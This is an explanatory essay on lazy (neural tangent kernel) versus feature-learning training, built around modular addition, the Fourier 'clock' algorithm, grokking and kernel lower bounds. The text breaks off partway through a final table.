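# Lazy and feature-learning training, and whether a neural network needs feature learning to acquire a compact algorithm

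## The question, and the example used to study it

Lazy training and feature learning are two ways a neural network can fit its training data. In lazy training, the network's features, which are the quantities it computes internally, stay almost as they were before training, and training changes how strongly each one counts towards the answer. In feature learning, also called rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. Two networks can give the same correct answers on the same training examples even though one has in effect stored the answers in a table and the other computes them by a short rule that generalizes to examples it wasn't trained on. The question is whether a network needs to change its features to acquire such a rule, or whether the rule can come from the random features it started with.

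### Networks, features and kernels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a two-layer network, the input is a list of numbers that goes first to a hidden layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. An output layer then computes a weighted sum of the neurons' values for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the largest sum. A feature is any quantity that the network computes from its input and uses to form its output, such as the value of a hidden neuron.

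Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w_new = w_old − ε∇L(w_old). Here ∇L is the list of rates at which the loss L changes with each weight, and the learning rate ε sets the size of the step. The training loss is measured on the examples used to compute these steps, and the test loss on examples kept aside. A network with a low training loss and a high test loss has fitted its training data without generalizing.

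A model whose features never change is like an estate agent who values flats from a printed form with boxes for floor area, number of rooms and distance to the station. The agent can learn from past sales how much each box should count, but can't add a box for street noise, however many sales there are. If φ_j(x) is the entry in box j for flat x, the agent's price is f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x), and learning changes only the weights w_j.

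The same agent has a second description. Each step of gradient descent adds to the w's some multiple of the form entries of past sales. If the w's start at zero, they therefore end as w_j = Σ_i a_i φ_j(x_i), a weighted sum over the flats x_i already sold. Put that into the first formula and the price becomes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i), with K(x, x′) = Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′).

K measures how similar two forms are, so the agent now prices a flat by its similarity to the flats in the file. A model that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs is called a kernel machine, and its fixed similarity function is called the kernel. The general form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) adds a constant and an optional final nonlinearity. Fixed features and a fixed kernel are therefore two ways to describe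 the same model. According to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), a network in the lazy regime also behaves as a kernel machine, and its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is made from the network's initial gradients.

The word "fixed" in the definition above excludes the kernel machines in Domingos's paper. His kernel accumulates along the path that the weights take during training, so it depends on training, and his coefficients a_i vary with the input. His result that every model learned by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine therefore doesn't settle whether a network needs feature learning to learn a short rule.

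Whether fixed features are a handicap depends on how well they suit the target. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) works through an example of fitting a smooth curve to noisy samples with a fixed list of polynomials. Gradient descent fits the data mainly with low-degree polynomials and uses the higher-degree ones sparingly, to absorb the noise, which suits a smooth curve. In the example researchers have mostly used to study compact rules, random features suit the target badly.

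### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The task is to take two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A table of p × p cells contains all the answers. The best-known experiment, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), used p = 113, which gives a table of 12,769 cells. It used a random 30% of the cells, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing.

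Each input number a is one-hot encoded as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position that stands for a and 0 everywhere else. Any two different numbers are then equally far apart, and nothing in the input marks 5 as the neighbour of 6, so the network has to learn anything it uses about the order of the numbers from the training answers. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), named for the delayed generalization its networks showed, compares the task to a Sudoku, in which the solver fills in blanks from the pattern of the filled cells alone. It also points out that, for a network that receives only abstract symbols, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

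A network can fit those answers with something like a table or with a compact algorithm. A compact algorithm is a procedure that is much shorter to describe than the table of training answers and also gives correct answers for inputs outside it. Each answer modulo 113 takes just under 7 bits, so the training answers alone come to about 26,000 bits, while a formula with a handful of constants needs a few hundred. As the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* stresses, both kinds of solution fit the training data equally well, so the data by themselves do not favour the algorithm.

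The network also has enough capacity to memorize the whole table, so lack of room does not force it to learn the rule. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) measured how much arbitrary information a small transformer can store. A transformer is the architecture behind current language models, and it uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions of the input. One with two layers and a width of 128 stored about 2.9 bits per trainable weight. The networks of Power and colleagues had the same depth and width, and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. At that rate they could store about a million bits, and the complete addition table modulo 97 needs only about 62,000 bits. The networks trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did no better than a lookup table, failing to generalize even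 when the training set contained 95% of the cells.

Zhong and Andreas also tested the simplest fixed-feature model on addition modulo 199. They froze a randomly initialized transformer of width 1,024 and trained only its output layer. It reached 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs and 0.4% on the test pairs, where guessing gives 0.5%. This is consistent with random features being poorly suited to the task, but it is weak evidence about lazy training itself because the model had not fitted its training data.

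### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that a successful network instead represents the numbers as points on a circle. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and the sum wraps around at p automatically because a full turn brings every angle back to where it was. The procedure has three steps.

1. For a few whole numbers k, the frequencies, represent a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and b likewise. The network does this in its embedding, the layer that replaces each symbol by a learned list of numbers.
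2. Combine them by the angle-addition identities. With w = 2πk/p, these are cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and return the c with the highest score.

An output layer can compute the score in step 3 directly, because cos(w(a+b−c)) equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which is a weighted sum of the two quantities from step 2. The harder part is computing the products in step 2. Attention can do this, and so can a hidden neuron that squares its input, since (cos u + cos v)² contains the term 2 cos u cos v.

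With p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and the single frequency k = 1, the number 5 is at 5/7 of a turn, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. The number 4 is at 4/7 of a turn, where the cosine is −0.90 and the sine is −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 2/7 of a turn, because the sum 9 wraps round to 2 modulo 7. The scores cos(2π(9−c)/7) are in the second column below, and the other two columns add the frequencies 2 and 3.

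| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 1, 2 | k = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer. Extra frequencies widen its margin over the other answers, because all the cosines equal 1 and add up at c = 2 but partly cancel elsewhere. The wider margin isn't needed for p = 7, but for p = 113 a single frequency puts the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the next-best answer, a gap that a little noise in the weights would outweigh. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough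 for a comfortable margin. They note that single-frequency networks exist but are rare. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### How researchers recognize a compact algorithm

Researchers first look for correct answers far outside the training set. A table of only the 3,830 training answers would do no better than chance on the other 8,900 or so pairs, so near-perfect test accuracy rules out such a table. It does not prove that the network runs a compact algorithm, because many heuristics, each right on only some of the inputs, can together cover a test set, and every symbol in this task's test pairs also appears in training. Correct answers on all 12,769 pairs, which are quick to check, would prove the network correct but not compact, since a complete table would also get every pair right.

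Accuracy also doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures, both of which count as compact. One network used the Fourier algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other, whose attention stayed constant, used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, whereas the Clock needs products. But the Pizza method also multiplies every score by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite each other. Using several circles helps because points that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.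 When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of all pairs right, compared with 91.4% with three.

Researchers can determine what a network computes by reverse-engineering its weights. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each part of their network, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. They found that nearly all of the map from hidden neurons to outputs lay in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of the predicted cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except these five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss above that of uniform guessing. These interventions are stronger evidence than the wave patterns,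 because a pattern can be present in the weights without affecting the output.

The method can also miss an algorithm that is present if the search uses the wrong terms. Earlier work on modular multiplication found a dense set of frequencies and interpreted it as a different, less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this density to the use of the Fourier transform that suits addition. Under the transform that suits multiplication, the weights of a transformer trained modulo 113 are sparse, and they show that the network adds the logarithms of its inputs. Failing to find a compact algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

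*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a network such a reading covers, using small transformers that return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 16.8 million inputs certifies 99.9% accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses part of the mechanism certifies 95% with about 2²⁵ operations. Shorter proofs that rely more on the mechanism certify 70% or less, because they need worst-case bounds for whatever in the weights the explanation leaves out. Even a network that contains a clean algorithm therefore also contains something the algorithm doesn't account for.

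### Grokking

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In their most striking run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, and it reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only near a million. Grokking made modular arithmetic a popular testbed because one training run contains both kinds of solution, first the table-like one and then the rule. Eric Michaud of MIT told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the set-up is "like a good model organism" for many aspects of deep learning.

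Researchers dispute why the delay occurs, and one proposal is that it marks a late move from lazy training to feature learning. The word "grokking" refers only to the timing. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss closed when they supplied enough data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression, a model with no hidden features to change. Grokking is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a compact algorithm.

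## How a network comes to act as a fixed-feature model, and what prevents it

Even when gradient descent can change every weight in a network, including those that define its hidden neurons, the network can end up behaving like a model with fixed features. This happens when fitting the training data takes such small changes to the weights that the output remains almost a linear function of them throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that infinitely wide networks behave like this under a common way of scaling their weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, then showed that width isn't essential, because almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

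### The linear approximation

Write f(w, x) for the network's output on input x when its weights are w, and w₀ for the weights before training. For weights close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + Σ_j g_j(x)(w_j − w₀,j),

where g_j(x) is the rate at which the output changes with weight j at the start of training. Chizat and colleagues call the right-hand side the linearized model. It is linear in the weights but usually not in x. The g_j(x) correspond to the boxes on the agent's form, though they can depend on the input in complicated ways.

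In a two-layer network, f = Σ_i a_i φ(b_i · x), where φ is the nonlinear function, b_i holds the input weights of neuron i and a_i is its output weight. The rate at which f changes with a_i is φ(b_i · x), the value of hidden neuron i. The rate for the kth input weight of neuron i is a_i φ′(b_i · x) x_k, where φ′ is the slope of φ. A lazy network uses both kinds of rate as fixed features, so it has many more of them than a network that trains only its output layer, like the frozen transformer that Zhong and Andreas tested on addition. If the smaller set fails, that doesn't by itself prove that the larger set would fail too.

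The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel these features define:

K(x, x′) = Σ_j g_j(x) g_j(x′).

Two inputs are similar in this sense if a small change to the weights that raises the output on one also tends to raise it on the other.

### What the network learns, and in what order

Suppose the loss is L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)², summed over the training examples, and the steps of gradient descent are very small. Each weight then changes at the rate −Σ_i g_j(x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i). Multiplying this by g_j(x) and adding over all the weights gives the rate at which the output changes on any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

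df(x)/dt = −Σ_i K(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i).

So an error on training example i changes the output on x in proportion to the similarity of x and x_i. This equation holds for every network as long as K is computed from the current weights. Training is lazy when using the initial K instead gives nearly the same result throughout training.

With K fixed, the equation has an exact solution. If r is the list of errors on the n training examples and K is the n × n matrix of similarities between those examples, then dr/dt = −Kr. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Each such pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others.

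If two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.9 to each other, equal errors on them have eigenvalue 1.9, and equal and opposite errors have eigenvalue 0.1. The equal errors shrink to 1% of their initial size by time 2.4, but the opposite errors take until time 46. A lazy network therefore learns what similar inputs have in common much faster than it learns how they differ. Jacot and colleagues gave this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, since noise in the data often lies in the directions that are learned slowly.

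If no eigenvalue is zero, the training errors all vanish in the end, and the prediction on a new input becomes

f(x) = f(w₀, x) + Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i),

where the coefficients a_i are the ones that make the formula exact on the training examples. This is kernel regression, and apart from the initial output it is the agent's second formula, the weighted sum of similarities to past sales. Among all weight changes with which the linearized model fits the data, gradient descent arrives at the one with the smallest sum of squares.

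Proofs that training converges often use this argument because linear models are easier to analyse than networks. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how networks learn features. The loss function also affects whether a network stays in the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues note that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network can eventually depart from its linearized model. Larger outputs continue to reduce the loss even after every training answer is right, so training keeps changing the weights.

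### A model with one weight

The smallest example has a single weight w and the output f = α(w² − 1), where α is the output scale. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1. The derivative of the output with respect to w is 2αw, and the kernel is its square, 4α²w². The model fits the target when w² = 1 + 1/α, and by then the kernel is (1 + 1/α) times its initial value.

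The linearized model is 2α(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α). The table compares it with the real model, and the last column shows the real model's output at this weight.

| α | Final w, real model | Final kernel ÷ initial kernel | Final w, linearized model | Real output at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.0025 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 101 | 51 | 26 |

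With α = 100, the weight moves by half a percent, the curve w² is nearly straight over that distance, and the linearized model is very accurate. With α = 0.01, the weight has to grow tenfold, and the linearized model overshoots the target by a factor of 26. The target and the family of functions are the same in every row, and all three models can output 1.

Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion for squared loss. Training is lazy if

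κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature of the output in the weights) ÷ (slope of the output in the weights)²

is much less than 1. In the one-weight model the distance is 1, the curvature is 2α and the slope is 2α, so κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.005 in the first row and 50 in the last. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with a large κ may still train lazily. They also proved that, over a fixed training time and from a zero initial output, the weights of a rescaled model move by an amount proportional to 1/α at most, and that its output stays within a similar margin of the linearized output.

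### Output scale, label scale and the size of the initial weights

Dividing the labels by α has the same effect as multiplying the output by α. For example, the model w² − 1 with the target 0.01 ends at w² = 1.01, as does the model 100(w² − 1) with the target 1. All that matters here is how far the output has to move relative to how strongly it responds to the weights. A larger output scale also makes the output move faster at a given learning rate, so Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α² to keep training times comparable.

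This method also sets the network's initial output to zero. A random network usually starts with a nonzero output, which a large α would also multiply, so training would first have to undo it. One common remedy is to subtract the initial output from the model, as the −1 does in the example. Another is to pair every neuron with one that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that their outputs cancel at the start.

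The effect of the initialization scale σ, the typical size of the weights before training, depends on the number of layers. If φ replaces negative values with zero and there are no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 4 in a two-layer network and by 8 in a three-layer network. Multiplying the initial weights by some factor is therefore equivalent to multiplying α by that factor squared with two layers and cubed with three. So in two-layer networks, laziness depends on σ²α. The one-weight model with initial weight w = σ and output α(w² − σ²) confirms this, because its final kernel is 1 + 1/(σ²α) times the initial one. For example, a weight that starts at 10 with α = 1 is exactly as lazy as one that starts at 1 with α = 100.

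Chizat and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network of 50 neurons, trained to match the output of a three-neuron network on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at the loss of the linearized model. They also plotted how the neurons moved in a two-dimensional version with 20 neurons. The neurons turned to line up with the three target neurons when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. The training loss was close to zero in both cases.

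### Width

Adding neurons makes a network lazier only if the rest of the set-up lets each neuron's weights move less relative to their initial size. A rough estimate for a two-layer network shows why. Suppose the network has N neurons, output scale α, weights of size about σ and inputs of size about 1. If every weight moves by δ in the direction that helps, each neuron's contribution changes by about σδ and the output by about ασNδ. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires δ to be about 1/(ασN), which is a fraction 1/(ασ²N) of the weight's initial size.

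Much therefore depends on how α changes with N. In a random network, the N contributions are positive or negative and partly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √N. Dividing the sum by √N keeps the initial output about the same size as N grows. Jacot and colleagues used this scaling, with weights of size 1. Each weight then moves during training by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000. The changes add up across the neurons, so the network still fits the data. Jacot and colleagues also note that the value of each hidden neuron changes less during training as the width grows, but that together these changes still contribute to what the network learns. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random draw of the initial weights and doesn't change during training.

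Dividing by N instead is called mean-field scaling. The fraction 1/(ασ²N) is then about 1 and the neurons keep moving at every width. The gradient for each weight shrinks as 1/N, so the learning rate has to grow with N. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings by training networks to imitate three neurons. The test loss got worse as they added neurons with division by √N, but stayed near zero with division by N.

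Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived the same product of scale and width by studying two-layer networks with no nonlinearity, in which α = 1 and every initial weight has a size of about σ. For a restricted class of data, they proved that the solution in the limit of large N depends on σ²N. Small values give feature learning and large values give lazy training. A network can therefore be lazy even if its weights and initial output are small. For example, with 100 million neurons and weights of size 0.001, the initial output is only about 0.01, but σ²N is 100.

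In deeper networks, dividing by N in every layer makes the values in the later hidden layers vanish as the network widens, because the random contributions to a hidden neuron sum to only about √N. According to *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021), suitable initial learning rates can limit this problem to the very start of training, and the features in every layer then change after the first step.

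Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for a parameterization that works at any depth, meaning a rule for how the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rate change with the width N. The standard parameterization draws initial weights that keep the values in each layer at a steady size, but it has no stable limit in which the network learns features. If the learning rate falls as 1/√N, the features move, but the output grows as √N after a single step. A learning rate that falls fast enough to keep the output stable leaves the features fixed in the limit.

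They resolved the conflict with two changes. Dividing the output by √N allows a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width, which is enough for some features to change. For every layer to learn, the network also starts with first-layer weights √N times smaller and multiplies them by √N whenever it uses them. This leaves the first layer's initial output the same, but each update now changes the layer N times as much. The result is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, because each weight matrix changes as much as it can without the output or the hidden values growing without limit as the network widens.

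An infinitely wide network can therefore be in either regime, and whether it is lazy depends on the parameterization. Lavie and colleagues attribute the regime to the relationship between initialization scale, learning rate and width. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same settings as control parameters that select between broad regimes. The claim that "wide networks are lazy" is incomplete without a description of how initialization scale and learning rate change as width grows.

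### Two solutions to the same data

The regime matters because two models that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on all other inputs. Woodworth and colleagues derived this difference exactly for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden units and connects to no others. The output is f(x) = Σ_i β_i x_i, as in ordinary linear regression, but the network computes each coefficient from two weights, β_i = u_i² − v_i². All the weights start at σ, so the coefficients start at zero.

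Suppose there is one training example, x = (2, 1) with y = 1. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 1 fit it. Gradient descent changes u_i at a rate proportional to the error, to x_i and to u_i itself, so u_i grows exponentially while v_i shrinks exponentially. This leads to

β_i = 2σ² sinh(x_i ν),

where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and ν measures the error accumulated so far, which is the same for both inputs. Training ends when ν is large enough for the coefficients to fit the example.

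If σ is large, a small ν is enough to fit the example. For small z, sinh z is close to z, so the coefficients are nearly proportional to the inputs and come out as (0.4, 0.2). If σ is small, ν has to grow until sinh z is approximately exponential. The first coefficient then grows roughly as e^(2ν) and the second as e^ν, so the first fits the example almost by itself while the second is still small. The last column of the table gives the NTK of the training example with itself after training, divided by its value before training.

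| σ | β₁ | β₂ | Final kernel ÷ initial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.421 | 0.158 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | about 1,990 |

Of all the solutions that fit, the lazy one, (0.4, 0.2), has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, 0.20 compared with 0.25 for (0.5, 0). The solution in the other limit, (0.5, 0), has the smallest sum of absolute values, 0.5 compared with 0.6. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the solutions in the two limits minimize these same quantities for any training set the network manages to fit. No fixed kernel is equivalent to minimizing the sum of absolute values.

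On a new input (0, 1), the lazy network predicts 0.2 and the network trained from very small weights predicts almost 0. Which prediction is better depends on whether the target uses the second input. If the target uses only r of d inputs, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log d when training starts from very small weights, and to d for the lazy network. If the target uses all the inputs about equally, starting from very small weights loses this advantage and the lazy network could do better.

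The lazy solution also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. Suppose the weights for the second input start twice as large as those for the first. The lazy solution to the same example becomes (0.25, 0.5), which gives the second input the larger coefficient, although the data give no reason for this. Training from very small weights still approaches (0.5, 0). In larger networks, the corresponding choice is the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

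Getting close to the small-weight limit can require extremely small initial weights. With x = (2, 1) the unwanted coefficient shrinks in proportion to σ, but with x = (1.1, 1), where the two inputs are almost equally useful, σ has to be about 10⁻¹¹ before β₂ falls to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues found that two-layer networks need exponentially small weights in the worst cases, while networks with three or more layers get close to the limit at much larger weights. Training also starts slowly from tiny weights, because the gradient vanishes when all of them are zero. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest initial weights at which the network still generalizes. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard initializations were right at the edge of the lazy regime.

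### Measuring the regime

The most direct measure is the relative change in the weights, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, where the bars denote the length of a vector. It works in the one-weight model but can mislead in wide networks. Under μP, a weight between two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%. But a hidden neuron adds up 10,000 such changes, and they don't cancel because gradient descent has coordinated them with the neuron's inputs. The neuron's value therefore changes by about as much as its initial size. So the features can change a lot even when the relative change in the weights is small.

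Measuring the change of the NTK avoids this problem, since it compares the network's responses to inputs. But a change in the kernel's size alone doesn't alter the final kernel regression solution. If training multiplied every similarity by 100, the coefficients a_i would become 100 times smaller and the predictions would stay the same. The solution changes only if the relative similarities change. Researchers can isolate this change by treating the kernel matrices from before and after training as lists of numbers and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the kernels differ only in size. In the one-weight model the kernel has only one entry, so it can grow a hundredfold without any change in relative similarity.

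Chizat and colleagues used a cruder indicator on VGG-11, an image-recognition network whose neurons output zero for some inputs. They measured the share of neurons that were active (nonzero) on the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% strongly suggests that the network stayed near its linearized model. As they raised α from 1 to 10,000,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell and then leveled off. A widened version of the network classified 89.7% of the test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

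Fixed features don't explain this whole gap. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training barely reduced the corresponding errors. A different method with fixed random features reached 84.2% on the same test. The experiment does establish that the ordinary versions of these networks were not lazy, regardless of what the theorems imply about their infinite-width limits.

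Kernel-task alignment indicates how much a network would gain by changing its features. Kumar and colleagues compute it as yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²), where K₀ is the matrix of initial NTK values on the test inputs and y is the list of correct answers. It is high if inputs with high kernel similarity have similar answers. For the two inputs above, with similarity 0.9, the answers (1, 1) give an alignment of 0.999 and the answers (1, −1) give 0.05, because the second target lies entirely in the slow direction. Alignment can be computed before training begins, so it does not show whether the features will change. A network with low alignment may still be lazy if its output scale is large.

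### Differences of degree and of direction

None of these measures has a natural threshold. The factor 1 + 1/(σ²α) in the one-weight model rises smoothly from 1.01 to 101, and the coefficients in the diagonal network shift gradually from one solution to the other. "Lazy" and "feature learning" name the two ends of a range, and a network with ordinary settings may well be between them.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a network's place in that range depends on the balance between its layers as well as the overall size of its weights. In the network f = ab, with one weight in each layer and the target 1, a changes at a rate proportional to b and b at a rate proportional to a, so a² − b² stays constant during training. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, b grows to about 0.1 while a hardly moves. The kernel a² + b² only goes from 100 to 100.02, so the network is lazy. If both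 start at 10, the initial output is 100 and both weights have to shrink to 1. The kernel then falls from 200 to 2, so this network is not lazy even though its weights also start large.

This fits with the earlier account of initialization scale. Each coefficient in the diagonal network is u² − v², which factors as (u + v)(u − v). Starting with u = v = σ therefore amounts to starting a two-layer network with one weight at 2σ and the other at 0. A large σ makes the network lazy because it makes this imbalance large while keeping the initial output at zero.

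The regime can also differ between parts of a single network. In the diagonal network with σ = 0.1, training multiplies the first input's contribution to the kernel by 23 and the second's by 3.5. If a third input were zero in the training example, its contribution would not change. Averaging over all three inputs would hide these differences.

Timing is a further difference. Nam and colleagues give the exact course of training for a network of this kind with small, balanced weights. Each product ab stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and then levels off at its target. If two such products have targets 1 and 0.5, inputs of the same typical size and weights that start at 0.01, the first is halfway to its target at time 4.6 and the second at 8.5. With weights that start at 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 13.1, so the gap grows from 3.9 to 6.2. For a good part of training, the network has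 finished learning one feature and barely begun to learn the other.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this picture to several kinds of layer used in practice. The theory of lazy training expands the network's output around random initial weights and keeps the first-order terms. This paper expands it around zero weights and keeps the second-order terms, which are the leading terms in most designs because the slope at zero vanishes. When the data allow the equations to separate, the directions switch on one after another, and smaller initial weights put the switches further apart. The paper doesn't describe this as a division into lazy and feature-learning directions, and the expansion assumes smooth nonlinearities and weights near zero. In a transformer's attention layers, the weights that determine what information is passed on enter the expansion at second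 order, but the weights that determine which inputs it is drawn from enter only at fourth order. The expansion therefore predicts that an attention layer starting from very small weights will begin by averaging its inputs and learn to select among them later.

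## What a fixed kernel cannot generalize

A lazy network can fit the training entries of a modular addition table perfectly and still predict the remaining entries hardly better than a stored list of the training answers would. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for squared error. The bound applies to every fixed kernel that treats the input symbols alike, including the kernel of a randomly initialized network with one-hot inputs. To generalize on the real addition table, such a kernel would also have to generalize on every version of it with the symbols renamed, and these versions differ in too many ways for one kernel to predict them all.

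### Two forms of the task

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their inputs on two forms of modular addition. In the classification form, the network receives a pair (a, b) and scores each of the p possible answers, so there are p² examples. In the regression form, it receives a triple (a, b, c) and outputs one number, which should be p if a + b equals c modulo p and 0 otherwise. There are p³ triples, and one in p is correct. One labeled pair contains as much information as the p labeled triples with the same a and b, because it shows which c is right and which are wrong.

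In the regression form, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of p. The results below compare other predictors with this one.

### Renamed symbols

Suppose we swap the symbols 5 and 80 wherever they occur as the first input. In the one-hot encoding, this exchanges two positions in the input list. Each position has its own weights into the hidden layer, and all these weights are initially drawn independently from the same distribution, so a starting network with the two sets of weights exchanged is exactly as likely as the original. From that exchanged start, gradient descent on the swapped data takes the same steps as before, with the two sets exchanged throughout, and the trained network treats 80 as it would otherwise have treated 5.

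The same reasoning applies to any renaming of the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers, even if each is renamed differently. This property is called permutation equivariance. Mohamadi and colleagues proved it for both gradient descent and its lazy approximation, and it also holds for Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. So on average over the random draws, a network does exactly as well on the addition table as on any renamed version of it.

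Equivariance alone doesn't prevent generalization, since the networks that find the Fourier algorithm are also equivariant. Those networks learn their features from the training answers, so they can learn different features for each renamed table. A kernel machine uses the answers only to set its coefficients, so the same similarity function has to work for every table.

### The lower bound

A kernel machine trained on n points outputs a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, x_i), whatever the answers are. These sums span at most n dimensions, and the renamed tables span far more. Once their common average is subtracted, the tables spread evenly over (p − 1)³ mutually perpendicular directions in the space of all functions on the triples, which is 884,736 directions for p = 97.

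In the explicit version of the theorem, Mohamadi and colleagues show that the expected squared error, as a fraction of the all-zero predictor's, is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p³) e^(2/(p−1)).

Their simpler statement is that a symmetric kernel method has at least half the error of the all-zero predictor unless it trains on a constant fraction of all p³ triples. For p = 97, the formula gives a fraction of about 48%. The bound holds even for the best coefficients chosen using the complete table, so stopping early or penalizing large coefficients can't avoid it.

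The table below gives the formula's values for p = 97. The last column gives the error of a lookup table that returns the right value for each training triple and 0 for all others.

| Share of triples used for training | Lower bound for the kernel machine | Lookup table |
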